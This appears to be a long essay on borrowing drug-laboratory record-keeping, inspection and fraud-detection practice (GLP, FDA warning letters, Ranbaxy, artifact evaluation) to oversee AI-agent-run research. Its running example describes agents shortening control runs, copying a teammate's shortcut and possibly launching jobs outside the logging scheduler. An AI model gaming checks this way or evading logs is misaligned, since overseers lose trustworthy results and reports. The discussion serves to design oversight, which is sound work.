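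The quality assurance unit keeps a copy of the protocol and inspects the study while it is under way, often enough to protect its integrity. After each inspection, the inspector signs a record of the date, the phase of the study, any problems, and what people did about them. If a problem is likely to affect the study's integrity, the inspector must tell the study director and management immediately. When the work is finished, the unit checks that the final report describes the methods accurately and that its results reflect the raw data. It then signs the statement of inspection dates that goes into the report.

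Some faults don't show up in the records, so someone has to watch the work to catch them. An inspector watching a technician dose rats may notice the wrong bottle, even if the form has the right name on it. In the running example, the 30-run confirmation starts at six in the evening and takes at most about two hours, including restarts. A colleague from another team could stay for all of it, see how the agents handle the first crash, and try to start a job without going through the scheduler. If the attempt works, other jobs may also be missing from the log.

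No one will inspect every overnight exploratory run. For frequently repeated work, the OECD allows process-based inspections, in which the quality assurance unit inspects an activity on a schedule rather than for a particular study. A company could inspect the handling of restarts one night a month. Some national authorities don't accept this as a substitute and want inspectors to see part of the experimental work in every study. That stricter rule seems practical for a confirmation run that lasts two hours.

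The quality assurance unit can't order anyone to fix a problem. Under the OECD guidance, its job doesn't include approving deviations or deciding whether a study has enough resources. Management must pass the unit's reports of rule-breaking to the study director and make sure someone corrects the fault. Managers can still ignore the unit, whose staff they employ.

### Why the unit's findings stay private

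FDA inspectors can read and copy the records of a study, but section 58.15 exempts the quality assurance unit's records of problems and the actions taken. Inspectors can see which phase the unit inspected, when, and who did the inspection. For example, they could learn who inspected the dosing on 3 March, but not what problems that person recorded. They can also ask management to certify that the unit performs its inspections and follows them up.

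The regulation gives no reason for the exemption. It is probably meant to encourage candour, since an employee who expects the FDA to read a note may soften it, or mention the problem aloud and write nothing down. But the exemption also means the FDA can't easily distinguish a laboratory that corrects its faults from one that records them and does nothing. A certificate doesn't help much if it comes from the managers who left the faults uncorrected.

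This drawback is smaller than it seems because the FDA can still inspect the raw data. If a technician gave the wrong dose and the dosing records show it, the FDA can find the error without the unit's note.

A machine-learning company could divide its records the same way. Its quality staff would write frankly about the four shortened controls in private notes, and an outside inspector would get the log, including all four restarts. If the company also withheld the log, it would be adopting only the part of the arrangement that protects it.

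### Government inspection and disqualification

Besides disregarding a study when the laboratory refuses inspection, the FDA can reject a single study for breaking the GLP rules. Disqualification is more serious because it applies to the whole laboratory. Under section 58.202, the head of the FDA may disqualify a laboratory only after finding all of the following:

- The laboratory broke one or more of the rules.
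- This adversely affected the validity of its studies.
- Lesser measures, such as warnings or the rejection of individual studies, have not made the laboratory comply or probably won't.

The laboratory first gets written notice and the chance of a hearing. If the running example came under these rules, the shortened controls could meet the first two conditions. The third would probably not be met, because the FDA could reject the study and the company could rerun four controls. It would be more likely to be met if agents shortened controls in study after study and researchers kept signing the reports despite warnings.

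After disqualifying a laboratory, the FDA ignores any new study the laboratory begins before it is reinstated. Under section 58.210, the FDA may also review every application that relied on the laboratory, including approved ones, and presume that the laboratory's earlier studies are unacceptable. The applicant may then have to show that the laboratory's failings didn't affect a particular study. If it can't, the FDA may have grounds to withdraw the approval.

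A drug company can thus lose a product because of another firm's records, so it has good reason to choose its laboratories carefully. Most AI companies run their own experiments and have no such customers, but they could shift the burden of proof onto their own teams. If a team's records turned out to be unreliable, managers would reopen every decision that rested on its studies, and the team would have to show which results were unaffected. The master schedule would list those studies.

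### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have so far given outsiders access by agreement. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes a passage in which he compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models.

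Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun receiving this access. Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

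OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot falls short of the promise.

| | FDA inspection under GLP | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilot |
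|---|---|---|---|
| Access | All required study records except quality assurance findings | Similar to an employee's | An agreed scope for each assessor |
| Publication | The FDA can publish a disqualification and the record behind it | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | The FDA applies its own disclosure rules | Anthropic can require some redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
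| Who pays | The FDA | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | METR takes no company money; Transluce may, if it discloses this |
| After a bad finding | The FDA can reject the study or disqualify the laboratory | METR can publish it | Assessors can publish it |

Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions, but it can remove much of the evidence for them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). The first large test was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).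 Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in METR's report, White (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The public can read METR's findings but not much of the data, whereas under GLP the FDA can read the raw data but not the internal inspectors' findings.

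Companies have secrets to protect. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators publish, partly from fear that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One of its sources pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information that shows how risky a model is. A government inspector who could read everything but publish little could check that information while protecting the company's secrets. Parliament could then ask the inspector whether METR's conclusions follow from the evidence.

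### Who pays, and what follows a bad finding

METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies or frontier-lab employees, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from the companies. In 2025 Transluce received 32 percent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

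Payment by the company doesn't by itself rule out an independent check, since GLP laboratories pay their own quality assurance staff. But those laboratories also face an inspector they didn't hire and can't dismiss. SE Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies.

The point about authority is the strongest of these. Whatever its social ties, METR has criticised Anthropic in public. METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and later expected Anthropic to publish a revised version. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models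 had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish that disagreement but couldn't make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

Amodei's next proposal, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), would give a bad finding stronger consequences. He called for legislation that would require evaluators inside frontier labs and let the government block risky training. The proposed blocking power would resemble the FDA's power to refuse to consider a study, except that the government could use it before the work was done.

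None of these arrangements includes routine inspection of individual studies. METR assessed the pace of research across a whole company, and Apollo is studying how models behave. Transluce comes closer because it is reviewing the quality of a particular set of tests. The nearest precedent in METR's list of its work is a review of the methods OpenAI used in safety experiments on its gpt-oss models, published in October 2025. METR made recommendations and reported how OpenAI had followed them up.

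A company that wants someone to compare a 30-run report with its log therefore needs its own quality assurance unit. Embedded evaluators could check the unit's work by choosing one finished study at random each month and repeating the comparison. Evaluators with employee-like access could probably start without a new agreement.

### Why agents on one team shouldn't check each other

Agents on one team can't provide independent checks on each other, even though using them would cost less, because they work towards the same result and read each other's messages. An agent that reads about a teammate's successful shortcut may treat it as permitted and copy it.

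A company that tests each agent alone could therefore underestimate how often its team will cheat. Suppose one of 20 agents shortens a control run at 5:21 a.m., and the other 19 see the scheduler accept the job and do the same. A researcher who asked those 19 later that morning whether the shorter schedule was acceptable might get similar answers from all of them because they had copied the same agent.

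An agent that copies a shortcut might still report a teammate for taking it, but a company shouldn't rely on this without testing its own agents.

The OECD's conditions for human inspectors carry over fairly well to AI agents. A checking agent should have no role in the study and no access to the team's messages or shared memory while it forms its first judgment. The lead agent shouldn't be able to choose, instruct or replace it. Agents from another team could check the study if they met these conditions, but teams that share a message board don't count as separate. Using another developer's model reduces shared blind spots, but that model could still pick up a habit from the messages it reads.

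The checker can't entirely avoid seeing the cheat, because it has to examine the records that contain it. But it can compare the settings and step counts first, record its findings, and only then read the agents' explanations. The company should also start a new checker for each study, with no memory of the previous study, so that a shortcut seen in one doesn't affect how it checks the next.

The company should have the checker report findings to the responsible researcher and the quality assurance unit, who can then stop the agents that saw the shortcut and start new ones from the approved instructions. The checker shouldn't post a warning about the shortened controls in the agents' shared channel, because it may teach the shortcut to agents that hadn't thought of it.

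## What Ranbaxy and FDA warning letters show

Drug makers have worked for decades with required records, internal quality units and government inspectors, and some have still submitted false data. The best-documented case is Ranbaxy, which was India's largest drug maker when the fraud began to come out in 2004. Its factories were subject to GMP rather than GLP, and Part 11 was already in force, though the FDA had stopped enforcing some of its clauses.

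### How the fraud came to light

The first warning came from the World Health Organization, which inspected Vimta, a contractor that had run clinical tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS medicines, and found identical results for different patients. (Vimta says it carried out the studies as required.) As Eban reported in *Dirty medicine* (2013), Ranbaxy's head of research then asked an engineer, Dinesh Thakur, to find out how widespread the problem was. Thakur's team compared the company's own data with what it had told regulators, and had enough for a preliminary report within ten days. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested eight of the 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000.

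The head of research presented the findings to board members in late 2004 and resigned within two days. Thakur left the following April and wrote to the FDA in August 2005. Much of this story depends on Thakur's account, and a former Ranbaxy official disputes part of it. But Eban also had more than 1,000 internal documents, and the FDA's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008) confirms that information the agency received in August 2005 led to its investigation.

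FDA inspectors visited Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in December 2004 and found nothing seriously wrong. When they returned in February 2006, the rules hadn't changed, but the inspectors now knew where to look. They found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that no logbook identified the drug samples in the test chambers.

Inspectors could miss problems even when they had a tip. The FDA gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice of the 2006 visits, and Thakur warned the agency that senior managers had moved into the factories to produce missing documents. Inspectors found problems at the Dewas factory, but the FDA did not consider them significant at the time. Ranbaxy later acknowledged that the same inspection had found incomplete testing records, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*.

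Testing the drugs didn't expose the fraud either, since a pill can contain the right dose even if the company invented the data in its application. The FDA sampled products from both factories in 2006 and announced that all of them met their specifications, though Eban reports that one acne drug had broken down faster than Ranbaxy claimed.

### What the records proved

Most of the official case concerned stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts. A drug company keeps samples at a set temperature and humidity and tests them at fixed intervals, such as three, six and nine months. FDA (2009) told Ranbaxy's chief executive that inspectors had found hundreds of these samples in refrigerators, where cold slows the breakdown the test is meant to measure. Ranbaxy had no clear record of when the samples went in, but estimated that some had been there for as long as 201 days. In many cases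 it had also run the three-, six- and nine-month tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, and reported them as if they were done months apart.

Ranbaxy itself supplied much of the proof. After an FDA warning letter in June 2006, the company checked its stability reports against the raw data, and its lawyer sent the results to the agency.

| What Ranbaxy checked | Errors it found |
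|---|---|
| 171 reports on refrigerated samples | Wrong test dates in all 171, and 122 wrong results |
| Data in pending applications | 2,257 wrong dates, and 1,385 errors in results or limits |
| Data in 15 approved applications | 1,676 errors of all kinds |

Nobody could have counted these errors from the submitted reports alone. Some probably came from careless copying, and Ranbaxy maintained that every refrigerated sample it checked had passed its tests. But carelessness doesn't easily explain why the company kept submitting false dates for two drugs after it had corrected those dates.

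The corrections weren't reliable either. For one cholesterol drug, the FDA received two sets of corrected reports on the same batches. Only one set disclosed that samples had been in a refrigerator, and some dates and results differed between them. Three people had prepared, checked and approved each set.

The clearest evidence about signatures comes from a March 2008 inspection of Batamandi, a unit of the Paonta Sahib site. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2008) says investigators compared the factory's records with the gate guards' log. In 14 cases, the supervisors who had signed to confirm that equipment was clean were not in the building that day. In four more, an employee had signed that he checked manufacturing steps on days when he was absent. He believed he didn't have to be present to sign, so a colleague took the records to him at another building. Ranbaxy's quality unit had reviewed the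 batch records without noticing.

The gate log was useful because it was kept for a different purpose, so nobody had made it agree with the batch records. Ranbaxy objected that the log was never meant to be accurate, then relied on it in the same paragraph to show that another employee had been present on other days. A machine-learning company has similar records, such as door entries and computer logins, which could show, for example, that a researcher who signed for 30 separate checks had been logged in for only two minutes.

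The FDA also told Ranbaxy that reading a cleaning log afterwards does not count as verifying the cleaning. That standard is too strict for most computing, because a researcher can still check a saved model's number of training steps the next morning, whereas a clean machine becomes dirty again. But it applies to anything that leaves no evidence. A researcher who was asleep when an agent deleted a failed run can confirm that the log mentions the deletion, but can't confirm what was in the run.

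### The penalties and the office of data reliability

In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 drugs from the two factories. In February 2009 it applied its Application Integrity Policy to Paonta Sahib. Under this policy, the agency ordinarily stops reviewing the science in a site's applications until it has determined whether the data are reliable. Ranbaxy then had to show that its data were genuine, much as applicants must after the FDA disqualifies a GLP laboratory.

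In January 2012 the government filed a consent decree, a court order that the company accepts without a trial. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* lists backdated tests among the problems, along with results for tests "for which no test samples existed". The equivalent in the running example would be a score with no saved model behind it, which a program could find by checking the list of scores against the list of saved models.

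Ranbaxy neither admitted nor denied the allegations in the decree. US District Court for the District of Maryland's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2012) required it to set up an Office of Data Reliability in the United States, with these duties and powers:

- The office audits every application before it goes to the FDA. The audit includes an audit trail and a certification from every employee who helped generate or process the data.
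- Its chief officer, or someone that officer appoints, reviews the audit trails for false statements and irregular data. The officer must send the FDA any trail that shows them.
- The officer certifies that, after diligent investigation and to the best of his or her knowledge, the data are accurate and complete in all material respects.
- The officer can prohibit the company from submitting an application.

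A GLP quality assurance unit has no such veto. But the officer works for the company and reports to its managing director, who could ignore advice to dismiss someone or withdraw an application. The decree therefore requires the officer to tell the FDA about any such advice within five days. An AI company could copy this rule without waiting for a regulator. If its quality staff recommended withdrawing a result, they would have to inform the board or an outside evaluator within five days, whatever the managers decided.

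The decree also required a telephone line for employees to report problems, anonymously if they wished, and an outside expert with no other financial ties to the company. Both seem sensible given that the case began with an employee whose managers wouldn't act.

On 13 May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Three concerned adulterated drugs and missing reports, and four concerned false statements to the FDA about the dates of stability tests. Florence, Luce and colleagues, in *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement*, put the total settlement at $500 million, with $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million for civil claims. Thakur received about $48.6 million of the civil settlement. According to Eban, prosecutors charged no current or former executives.

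Ranbaxy also acknowledged in its plea that outside consultants had told it about the violations in 2003 and 2005. So the independent check worked, but the company did not fix the problems.

The violations continued after the decree. The FDA's list of *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* shows that the agency took action under the decree against a factory at Mohali in September 2013 and another at Toansa in January 2014. Staff at Toansa had retested materials that failed until they got acceptable results, and didn't report the failures, according to CPhI Online's *FDA Prohibits Ranbaxys Toansa, India Facility from Producing and Distributing Drugs*. The Office of Data Reliability was supposed to audit applications from both factories, but the decree didn't require it to supervise their everyday tests.

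Inspectors can disagree. Gaffney (2014), in *As EMA Gives Ranbaxy Facility Banned by FDA the All-Clear*, reported that European regulators found no serious issues at Toansa a few months later. Ranbaxy may have corrected the faults by then, or the two agencies may have applied different standards.

### Common findings in electronic records

In many drug-factory laboratories, someone has switched off the software's audit trail, so a deleted test leaves no trace. Where the trail is on, several chemists may share one login, so it doesn't show which of them deleted a test. Staff with administrator rights may also be able to change the computer's clock and give a late test an earlier date. In each case, the software may have every feature that Part 11 describes.

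Inspectors also commonly find unofficial tests. RAPS's *FDA Warning Letter to Sun Pharma Finds Trash Bags* describes how inspectors in 2013 found staff at a Sun Pharma factory running "trial" analyses of samples. This practice lets a laboratory repeat a test privately until the sample passes and only then run the official test, whose audit trail may look perfect. Researchers can use the same trick by rehearsing a machine-learning experiment before registering it.

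RAPS's *FDA Cracks Down on Indian Manufacturers* (2013) describes an accusation that another factory, owned by Fresenius Kabi, had stored some samples, data and results outside its official systems. RAPS's *In Second Warning Letter to Wockhardt* reports that a Wockhardt employee told an inspector that there were no more records to see. The inspector then went back to the waste area and found the missing originals in a different bag.

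These are the FDA's allegations against companies it had reason to pursue, but they are still useful as a list of ways to get around a record system.

### How often warning letters mention data integrity

The FDA sends a company a warning letter when it has found significant violations and wants them corrected. *What 2025 FDA Warning Letters Tell Us About GMP Compliance* (Pazhayattil, Ingram and Bhimavarapu, 2025) reviews 85 letters to makers of finished drugs, posted between 1 January and 9 December 2025. Data integrity came up in 15 percent of the letters overall, and in 60 percent of those to sites in India, 21 percent in China and 10 percent in the United States.

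The Indian percentage is uncertain because it is based on so few letters. About 13 of the 85 letters, or 15 percent, raised data integrity. American sites received 59 percent of all the letters, or about 50, so about five of the 13 were American. That leaves about eight for the rest of the world, and only some of those can be Indian. Pazhayattil and colleagues suggest the disparity may reflect differences in quality culture, but one or two letters more or fewer would change the Indian percentage a great deal. They also don't explain how they decided that a letter raised data integrity, and all three are consultants who advise companies on such problems.

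Most of the letters were about more basic failures. The most common citation, in 49 letters, was for not testing the identity of ingredients. Another 22 letters cited poor review of production records or poor investigation of failures. Those tasks are closer to what a signer of agent-run research would do. A company can do them badly without falsifying anything, so the 15 percent doesn't measure how often people sign without checking.

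The number of letters also depends on how the FDA chooses and conducts its inspections. *An Analysis of FDA Warning Letter Citations from 2019-2023* (2024) used software to collect and classify the letters. It found that the agency issued 2.98 letters per 100 inspections in 2019 and 4.27 in 2023, an increase of 43 percent. The pandemic disrupted inspections in those years and the agency shifted its priorities, so the rate may have risen because it visited riskier sites rather than because companies behaved worse.

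GLP warning letters are too rare to show a trend. Hogan Lovells' *FDA medical device inspections in 2025* (2025) counted two in the device field by 4 September 2025 and none by the same date in 2024. The FDA announced letters to two nonclinical laboratories later in September 2024, so a slightly later cut-off could have removed the difference.

### Fraud in GLP laboratories

Craven Laboratories, in Austin, Texas, tested pesticides for chemical companies that needed approval from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In March 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating whether the laboratory had falsified data. The owner, Don Craven, pleaded guilty four days into his trial and became the fifteenth person at the laboratory to admit guilt. Prosecutors had also charged the head of the laboratory's quality assurance unit.

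That last charge matters for anyone copying GLP, because the unit's head worked for the same owner as the technicians the unit was supposed to check. According to Monsanto, which had used the laboratory's studies, members of a task force of pesticide companies were the first to notice irregularities. Those companies had an interest in the data being right, and several later sued the laboratory for their losses.

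The most recent cases involve laboratories that test medical devices, for example for whether a material harms living tissue. In September 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link and SDWH, about poor oversight and animal care violations. It wrote to Mid-Link again on 30 December about the reliability of its data and received a reply on 29 January. In its next letter, on 26 February, FDA (2025) concluded that the laboratory had "copied the results of another study or created falsified or otherwise invalid data". It reached the same conclusion about SDWH.

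According to FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity*, the agency now rejects all study data from both laboratories until they deal with the problem. Lachman Consultants' *Data Integrity in Device Submissions* (June 2026) described letters to three firms with the same finding. The finding's wording leaves open whether a laboratory copied results, invented them or produced invalid data in some other way, so it doesn't establish that any particular person intended to deceive.

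The agency reached these conclusions through data analysis. Real measurements vary, so two separate studies with the same numbers are suspicious even if both have complete paperwork. The WHO inspectors noticed the same thing in the data from Vimta's patients. Kathy Spreen, a Ranbaxy executive, also became suspicious because the company's blood-test curves matched those of the brand-name drugs too closely.

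This kind of check would be easy for a machine-learning company. Two training runs with different seeds should almost never have identical scores at every step. The 600 runs in the running example make 179,700 pairs, which a computer can compare in seconds. The company could also compare these runs with every run it has ever logged. The check would catch an agent that copied old control scores to save time, but it wouldn't catch the four shortened controls, because their scores were real.

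### The AI agent that never mentioned validation

The FDA has already sent a warning letter to a company that relied on AI agents for its compliance work (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, 2 April 2026). Purolea, in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drugs, including products for shingles and genital herpes. Its owner told inspectors in October 2025 that the company had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records. The inspectors pointed out that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, or shown that it could reliably make the product. The owner replied that the AI agent had never said validation was required.

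The letter says that a company using AI to create documents must review them for accuracy and compliance with GMP. If Purolea resumes production, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation an agent provides for GMP work. AI was only part of the problem, as inspectors also found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes.

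The letter holds the company responsible. An AI agent's mistake or silence doesn't excuse the company, and another agent can't give the final clearance. A warning letter states only the FDA's view of one company's conduct, but other drug makers would be unwise to expect different treatment.

The FDA says much less about how good the review has to be. The review is meant to make sure the documents are accurate and compliant, but the FDA doesn't say what the reviewer must know, whether checking a sample is enough, how long the review should take or what evidence of it the company should keep. An owner who glanced at each document and clicked "approve" would have failed to ensure accuracy, but an inspector might not be able to show this unless a document turned out to be wrong.

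Reviewing the agent's output might not have helped Purolea anyway. The agent left out validation, and a reviewer who didn't know the law required it could have read every page without noticing the omission. The reviewer needed a separate list of what the law requires. For the same reason, a researcher should compare an agent's report with the protocol.

### Preventing, detecting and proving fraud

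Enforcement cases are selective evidence, though tempting to use because they are vivid and numerous. They include only violations that inspectors found at the sites they chose to visit and that the agency considered worth pursuing.

Differences in inspection rates alone can make counts of offenders misleading. According to a government report cited by Eban, regulators inspected 40 percent of domestic drug factories in 2009 and 11 percent of foreign ones. Suppose there were 1,000 factories of each kind, 5 percent of each kind falsified data, and inspectors caught half of the offenders they visited. They would catch ten domestic factories and about three foreign ones.

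There is also no comparison group of similar companies without record rules, because every company that legally sells drugs in the United States has to follow GMP. IBT falsified its studies before GLP existed and Craven did so afterwards, but two cases are too few to show whether fraud became rarer.

The evidence therefore can't establish that record rules prevent fraud. Ranbaxy and Craven show that the rules don't stop a company whose managers are willing to break them. Many other people may have considered changing a result and decided against it because the raw data would expose them, but they don't receive warning letters, so this evidence doesn't include them.

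The evidence is better that records help people detect fraud, though usually after something else has raised suspicion. Thakur's team found the false filings by comparing them with the company's data, and the gate log showed that the supervisors had been absent. Yet Ranbaxy's required records had not alerted the inspectors who visited in 2004. Suspicion came from a Ranbaxy employee, Craven's customers, and repeated numbers at the device laboratories. Whistleblowers probably play a smaller role than famous cases suggest, since problems that routine inspections catch early rarely become famous.

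The evidence is strongest for the claim that record rules make fraud provable. Ranbaxy had to report when it tested its drugs, so a false date became a false statement to the government. Four of the seven felonies were of that kind. Without the required dates and raw data, the FDA would have had only Thakur's word against the company's. The cases are a biased sample, though, because a company that destroys its records thoroughly may never be taken to court. The records also proved more about Ranbaxy than about any individual there, which is disappointing because the rules are supposed to make named people accountable.

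An AI company adopting such rules should therefore expect them to help most once someone suspects a problem. It would need other ways to prompt that suspicion, such as a safe way for staff to report problems and automatic searches for repeated results.

The company could also collect evidence that drug regulators never had on whether the rules prevent faults. Agent-run studies are quick and numerous, so it could apply the full rules to a randomly chosen half of its covered studies while the scheduler logged all of them in the same way. Independent staff would then check every report against the scheduler's log without knowing which rules had applied. If the full rules cut the share of reports with a serious fault from 20 percent to 5 percent, about 75 studies in each half would usually be enough to show it. The staff would need to check both halves against the same log. Otherwise, better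 records under the full rules would reveal more faults, and the rules would seem to cause them.

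## Artifact evaluation and reproducibility badges as a lighter method

The FDA had to judge Ranbaxy by its records because nobody can quickly repeat a nine-month stability test. Computer scientists can often repeat a published experiment by running its code again, and many of their conferences ask volunteers to try, a process called artifact evaluation. An artifact is a digital object created for a study or produced by it, such as software, data or analysis scripts. Artifact evaluation requires much less of researchers than GLP does, but it also checks less.

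### How a conference checks an artifact

*Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys* (D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues, 2025) describes the process at a large conference on computer systems. Taking part is optional, and the check starts only after the conference has accepted the paper.

1. The authors submit the artifact and choose which badges to apply for. They add an appendix that lists the paper's main claims, the hardware needed and the steps for reproducing each experiment.
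2. Volunteers, mostly graduate students and early-career researchers, make sure they can open and start everything. In 2025 they had a week for this.
3. They run the experiments and put anonymous questions to the authors, who can repair the artifact as they go.
4. The volunteers agree on which badges to award. The badges appear on the paper's first page, and the authors deposit the final artifact in a permanent archive.

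The evaluators work from the authors' own list of claims. Nobody tells them what the paper's reviewers thought most important, and evaluators have asked several times why a result that seemed central was missing from the list.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes many of these conferences' papers, defines five badges.

| Badge | What earns it |
|---|---|
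| Artifacts Available | The authors put the artifact in a permanent public archive |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Functional | Evaluators find it documented, consistent, complete and runnable, with evidence that it works as intended |
| Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable | It is functional, and its documentation and structure are good enough for others to adapt it |
| Results Reproduced | Another team obtains the main results using the authors' artifacts, at least in part |
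| Results Replicated | Another team obtains the results using artifacts it developed independently |

The first badge doesn't require anyone to run the code. secartifacts, a guide for security conferences, explains that the badge sets no standard for functionality, correctness or documentation. The last two badges, "reproduced" and "replicated", are easy to confuse because ACM swapped their names in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). A "replicated" badge from before May 2020 means what "reproduced" means now.

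*Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (2020) points out that ACM leaves each conference to interpret the badge definitions. At EuroSys, a minimal working example can earn the Functional badge, even though ACM asks for completeness. According to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, the Results Reproduced badge requires evaluators to get results consistent with the paper's main claims, within an allowed tolerance.

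The database conference SIGMOD introduced a similar process in 2008. The software engineering conference ESEC/FSE was the first to call it "artifact evaluation", in 2011, and ACM standardised the badges in 2017. Other groups have since copied the badges, including ETAPS, a family of European software conferences. EuroSys received 22 artifacts in 2021 and 45 in 2025, when its committee had 98 members. Machine-learning conferences had no such process as of July 2025, according to D'Elia and colleagues, although volunteers could try to reproduce papers through a separate annual challenge.

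### What studies of the badges have found

About 58 percent of the papers that EuroSys accepted from 2021 to 2025 went through artifact evaluation. They earned 161 Available badges, 136 Functional and 75 Reproduced, so only about 28 percent of accepted papers had their results reproduced. The other papers' results weren't necessarily wrong, because some experiments took too long or needed hardware that the evaluators couldn't get.

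EuroSys artifacts receive three reviews on average. If each review took eight hours, volunteers would have spent 24 hours per artifact, or 1,080 hours on the 45 artifacts of 2025. Across software engineering conferences, most artifacts get the badges their authors request, according to *Crowdsourcing the State of the Art(ifacts)* (2021). That could mean evaluators are lenient, or that authors request only the badges they expect to earn.

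The largest study, *A Retrospective Study of One Decade of Artifact Evaluations* (2022), predates research agents. Winter, Timperley and colleagues examined 3,650 articles from software engineering and programming-language conferences held between 2011 and 2020. They compared citations separately for each of 64 conference editions and found that papers with evaluated artifacts weren't cited significantly more in any of them, so a badge probably won't bring a paper more readers.

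Among papers that linked to an artifact, Winter and colleagues found no working link for 0.4 percent of those with an Available badge, compared with 9.7 percent of those without one. The badge's storage rule probably explains much of the difference, since 23 percent of links to university and other institutional websites had broken, compared with 1 percent of links to permanent identifiers. Newer links have also had less time to break. Researchers whose artifacts were evaluated kept working on their code for longer, but careful researchers may be more likely both to seek evaluation and to maintain their software.

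*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine-learning papers from a decade of four leading security conferences. Only 40 percent of the papers came with artifacts, and 44 percent of those artifacts ran, so about 18 percent of the papers had working code. Artifact committees made no statistically significant difference to whether code was available or worked. This is the most discouraging evidence against artifact evaluation, but the committees were optional and could not have helped papers that were never submitted to them.

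Badged code can also stop working as other software changes. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found that 41.7 percent of the badged papers it examined from 2024 had versioning problems, such as failing to state which versions of other programs the code needs. The sample was small, with 63 badged papers across six years. Even when code runs, it may not be possible to tell whether the results are reproducible. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026), which tested artifacts from a leading conference, could not assess reproducibility when a program produced raw output and came with no script for converting it into the published numbers.

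### Checklists

A checklist is lighter still, because nobody has to run the code. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, introduced one in 2021, on which authors state whether their paper discloses training details, error bars and computing resources. In an earlier survey of 400 papers from two AI conferences, cited by Keita and Homan, Gundersen and Kjensmo found that the papers documented only 20 to 30 percent of the details needed to reproduce the work.

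REFORMS is a longer list for any science that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which cover a study's code, data, hardware, experimental design, goals and limitations. One of its leaders, Arvind Narayanan, told Lyon (2024), in *Science has an AI problem. This group says they can fix it*, that "we want to keep honest people honest." A checklist can do that by reminding researchers about problems such as leaks between training and test data, but it can't stop someone from inventing results and ticking every box.

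A similar effort covers AI evaluations, the tests that measure what models can do. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. *Evaluation Cards* (June 2026) includes a systematic review of evaluation practices that supplied material for the study, which was then still in progress. The review relied on highly cited work, so it may under-represent newer practices, which matter here because the problems of agent-run research are mostly new. A consensus would show only that experts favour a practice, and someone would still have to test whether following it makes results more accurate.

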